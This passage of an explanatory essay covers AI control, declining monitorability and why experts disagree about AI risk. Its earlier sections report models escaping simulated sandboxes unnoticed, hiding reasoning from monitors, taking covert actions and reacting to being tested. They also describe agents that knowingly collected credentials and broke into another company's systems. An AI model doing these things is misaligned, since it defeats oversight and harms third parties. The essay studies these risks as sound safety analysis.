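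That is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order, and in September the alert could have taken up to 15 minutes. The system has a clear advantage over the behaviour that Palisade tested because it doesn't need the model to cooperate, but the model must still be on OpenAI's computers. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its new barriers and that they had found ways through, including new routes to the internet. It is much better for the company to find such gaps in its own tests, but a model more capable than the testers might find others.

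### Models are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitoring, and there is evidence that monitoring is getting less effective. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute warned that monitorability was likely to decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

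凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main results:

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts that escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm | under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

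A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch only what the model writes down. An AI that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down could plan something harmful the same way, though solving maths problems silently doesn't show that it would. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

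Researchers had told Mythos 5.2 to escape, and they were testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The model still refused in 64% of runs. The 45% covers only the rest, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%). The monitor, which had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

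The test measured what models can do when told to, rather than what they choose to do. For superintelligence, the trend in this ability matters more than its current level. The ability has increased, though not steadily, since the newest model tested, DERWENT, did worse than Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as essential because developers can't yet guarantee that models will behave as intended. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the decline in how well models can be monitored would reverse by itself.

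This also makes OpenAI's evidence about Hugging Face less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors would have worked well in July largely because the agents wrote down their plans. If future models do more of their thinking without writing it down, the same monitors will have less to check.

### How often models stay within their limits

Most of these tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, and news reports cover cases where something went wrong. Neither is representative of ordinary use, in which models usually do roughly what people ask.

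Some of the best evidence of improvement comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models to read and reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the fall came from the model recognising that it was being tested, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

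Developers have also made it harder for users to get models to break their rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that the institute's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safeguards of one model but several hours for a model of a later generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found one for every system they tested. The result mainly concerns misuse by people, and a model that resists a malicious user may still pursue the wrong goal on its own.

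Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. For the payments firm with a £10,000 daily cap, an AI that broke a rule in 0.4% of difficult cases might be acceptable. That rate is less acceptable where one failure can spread, as it did at OpenAI in July, when one agent started the main message board. A model that passes 1,000 test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 20,000 agents running at once, that would mean about 60 failures.

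## Why experts disagree about control, and how the date matters

Experts who have seen the same test results and incident reports still disagree about whether people can constrain much more capable AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, this happens even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations. A few researchers have therefore studied the disagreement.

### Tool or agent

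*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as what Field calls a controllable tool expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives". They also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

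Overall, 35% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The average agreement rating was 2.9 among academics, 2.7 in industry and 1.3 among safety researchers. It was higher among people who wanted AGI soon (3.4) than among those who never wanted anyone to build it (1.8).

The clusters are correlations between answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

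Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic ideas in AI safety, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract understates their knowledge by saying that only 21% had heard of it.) Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought they could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

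Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation may also arise partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

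The survey included a small experiment on this point. Each respondent read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Five minutes of reading can't cover the arguments in depth, but the result doesn't suggest that hearing them would change sceptics' minds. The sample was also small, since only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. About ten at most were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

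### What AI authors said about control

The 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers is better evidence of what ordinary researchers think. Grace and colleagues asked 661 of them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of these, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. A separate group estimated the chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way, and 47% of them gave at least 10%.

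The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. These probabilities are therefore rough, but they show that worry about control extends well beyond safety researchers.

Respondents were more doubtful that AI systems would take actions to gain power, which is one step in the argument. When asked about 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, the median respondent gave at least about even odds to all but this one.

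Some respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people tell it to, even when that isn't what they want. Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers make sense together if human-level AI is decades away, and the survey's combined forecast for HLMI was 2047. A researcher who came to expect it in 2028 might think the problem more valuable to work on today, even if she thought it no harder than before.

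In the same survey, 55% of AI authors said people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. Field gives nearly the opposite explanation, attributing scepticism about the risks to misunderstanding.

### Eight weeks of argument

If misunderstanding were the main cause, a long, careful discussion should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group were specialists recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were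 superforecasters.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
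| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The worried group's forecast did fall by five points, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

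Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said anyone's beliefs had changed, while 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a reassuring discovery by 2030 at 20%. She might lower her forecast to 6.2% if the discovery happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these forecasts average to her original 25%.

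One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would be more worried if it happened, and the worried group would be less worried if it didn't. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did some of what the question describes by collecting credentials and breaking into another company's systems. But OpenAI could still stop them, so a sceptic could reasonably say the most important part, avoiding shutdown, hasn't happened.

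The two groups agreed that AI would almost certainly surpass people at most cognitive work this century. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how soon AI would far exceed people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

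The gap nearly disappears in the last row of the table, partly because that question also covered less extreme harms, such as AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. But the small gap also suggests that many sceptics thought serious harm from AI would take centuries, rather than that it would never happen.

### Loss of control without extinction

In this study, catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. If AI took over every important decision but left eight billion people comfortable, that would not count, even though people would have lost control.

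The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a definition closer to the control problem. In its loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such systems would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that current systems may show early signs of these abilities. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some call them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because they would be so severe.

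A single probability can also hide how little a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two sides are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Someone who answers "1/6" and someone who answers "4/6" may know the same things about the die.

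This may partly explain why one person can give very different figures for AI risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying 10% over 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

### What present good behaviour shows

Besides dates, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Patel, who hosted their discussion in November 2026, identified this as a second crux. Part of the discussion was about whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Children often become more capable than their parents and still care about them because of how they grew up, but invaders have no such history with the people they conquer.

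The good behaviour of today's models is evidence for the more hopeful view because it largely results from training, and a new model trained in a similar way will probably have many of the same habits. But today's models have had few chances to gain much by turning against people, so they may have behaved well only because they had little reason not to. The Hugging Face attack is also a reason not to rely on general niceness, since many agents recognised that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway.

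Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in 2025, but he doesn't find their behaviour very reassuring. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen is less worried about this than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Good behaviour towards users wouldn't remove that danger, since the user might be the oppressor.

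Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. For example, an AI that pays invoices correctly because it has a strange fascination with matching numbers is a safe bookkeeper, as long as it never receives an invoice that this fascination would make it handle badly. Carlsmith hopes that people can use such AIs to help make the next generation safe.

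This standard is much easier to meet than making an AI behave well in every conceivable situation. But one of those situations is an AI's first real chance to take over, which Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't rehearse. Present behaviour is therefore good evidence about the next model doing similar work, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with real power.

### How the two disputes fit together

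People with similar dates can have very different views about control.

| Person | Expected date | View of control |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | People will probably lose control unless companies slow down substantially |
| Paul Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | No single current method has better than even odds; wants a pause |
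| Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI" possibly in 2027 | Possible with slower progress and outside checks |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Possibly within a year or two; probably within two decades | Not possible with anything like current methods |
| Ege Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Too early to pause |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Large effects over decades | Possible with fairly ordinary safeguards |

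Nobody in the table both expects human-level AI to arrive late and has little hope of controlling it. Such people may exist, but they have less reason to campaign now. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration come closest, giving a 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years.

In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 people from the Summit on Existential Security, those who gave earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

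A simple calculation shows why the date explains so little of the disagreement about risk. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, and the chance of losing control is 40% if it arrives before 2029 and 20% if it arrives later. Someone who gives the early date a 50% chance, roughly as Kokotajlo does, gets a total risk of 30%. Someone who gives the early date a 20% chance, as Erdil does, gets 24%. If the chances of losing control were instead 4% and 2%, the totals would be 3% and 2.4%. In this example, the disagreement about control changes the risk tenfold, compared with about a quarter for the disagreement about dates.

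An early date still matters because it leaves less time to find better methods and agree on rules. A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes in the most dangerous systems. If developers need three months to notice, understand and fix a serious fault, a six-month takeoff allows two corrections and a five-year takeoff allows 20. The process may take longer than three months. At OpenAI, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the decision to begin halting the tests, and most of the repairs had not yet begun.

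The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff can vary independently. If AGI arrived in 2040 and became superintelligence within six months, researchers would have many years to study weaker systems but little time with the dangerous ones. If it arrived in 2027 and takeoff lasted ten years, the reverse would be true. Which is safer depends on whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger systems, which is much the same question as the second crux. Someone who thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from today's models should also expect less from another decade of experiments on them.

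A late date therefore doesn't make the problem solvable. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a date, and if it is right about current methods, it will still apply in 2060 unless somebody finds better methods. Researchers may also spend the extra years on other things, as the AI authors' answers about Russell's problem suggest. Computing power will probably become cheaper, which would allow more groups to build dangerous systems and make any limit harder to enforce. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. Someone who rejects only the claims about speed still has to explain how people will control the AI when it arrives.

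The problem could still be solvable if the date is early. If current methods are nearly good enough, developers might need only a few years of hard work, especially with AI's help. An early superintelligence would probably also come from one of a few companies, which governments could regulate more easily than hundreds. Kokotajlo's warning is conditional, since he expects people to lose control "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That is a terrible risk, but it leaves an even chance of avoiding disaster in one of the least favourable cases.

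The control problem could also affect the date. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. An AI that fakes results or games its tests is a poor researcher, so a company might have to make its AI more trustworthy before its research could speed up much. That would give people some protection against careless or dishonest work, but none against an AI that did excellent research so that the next system would share its goals.
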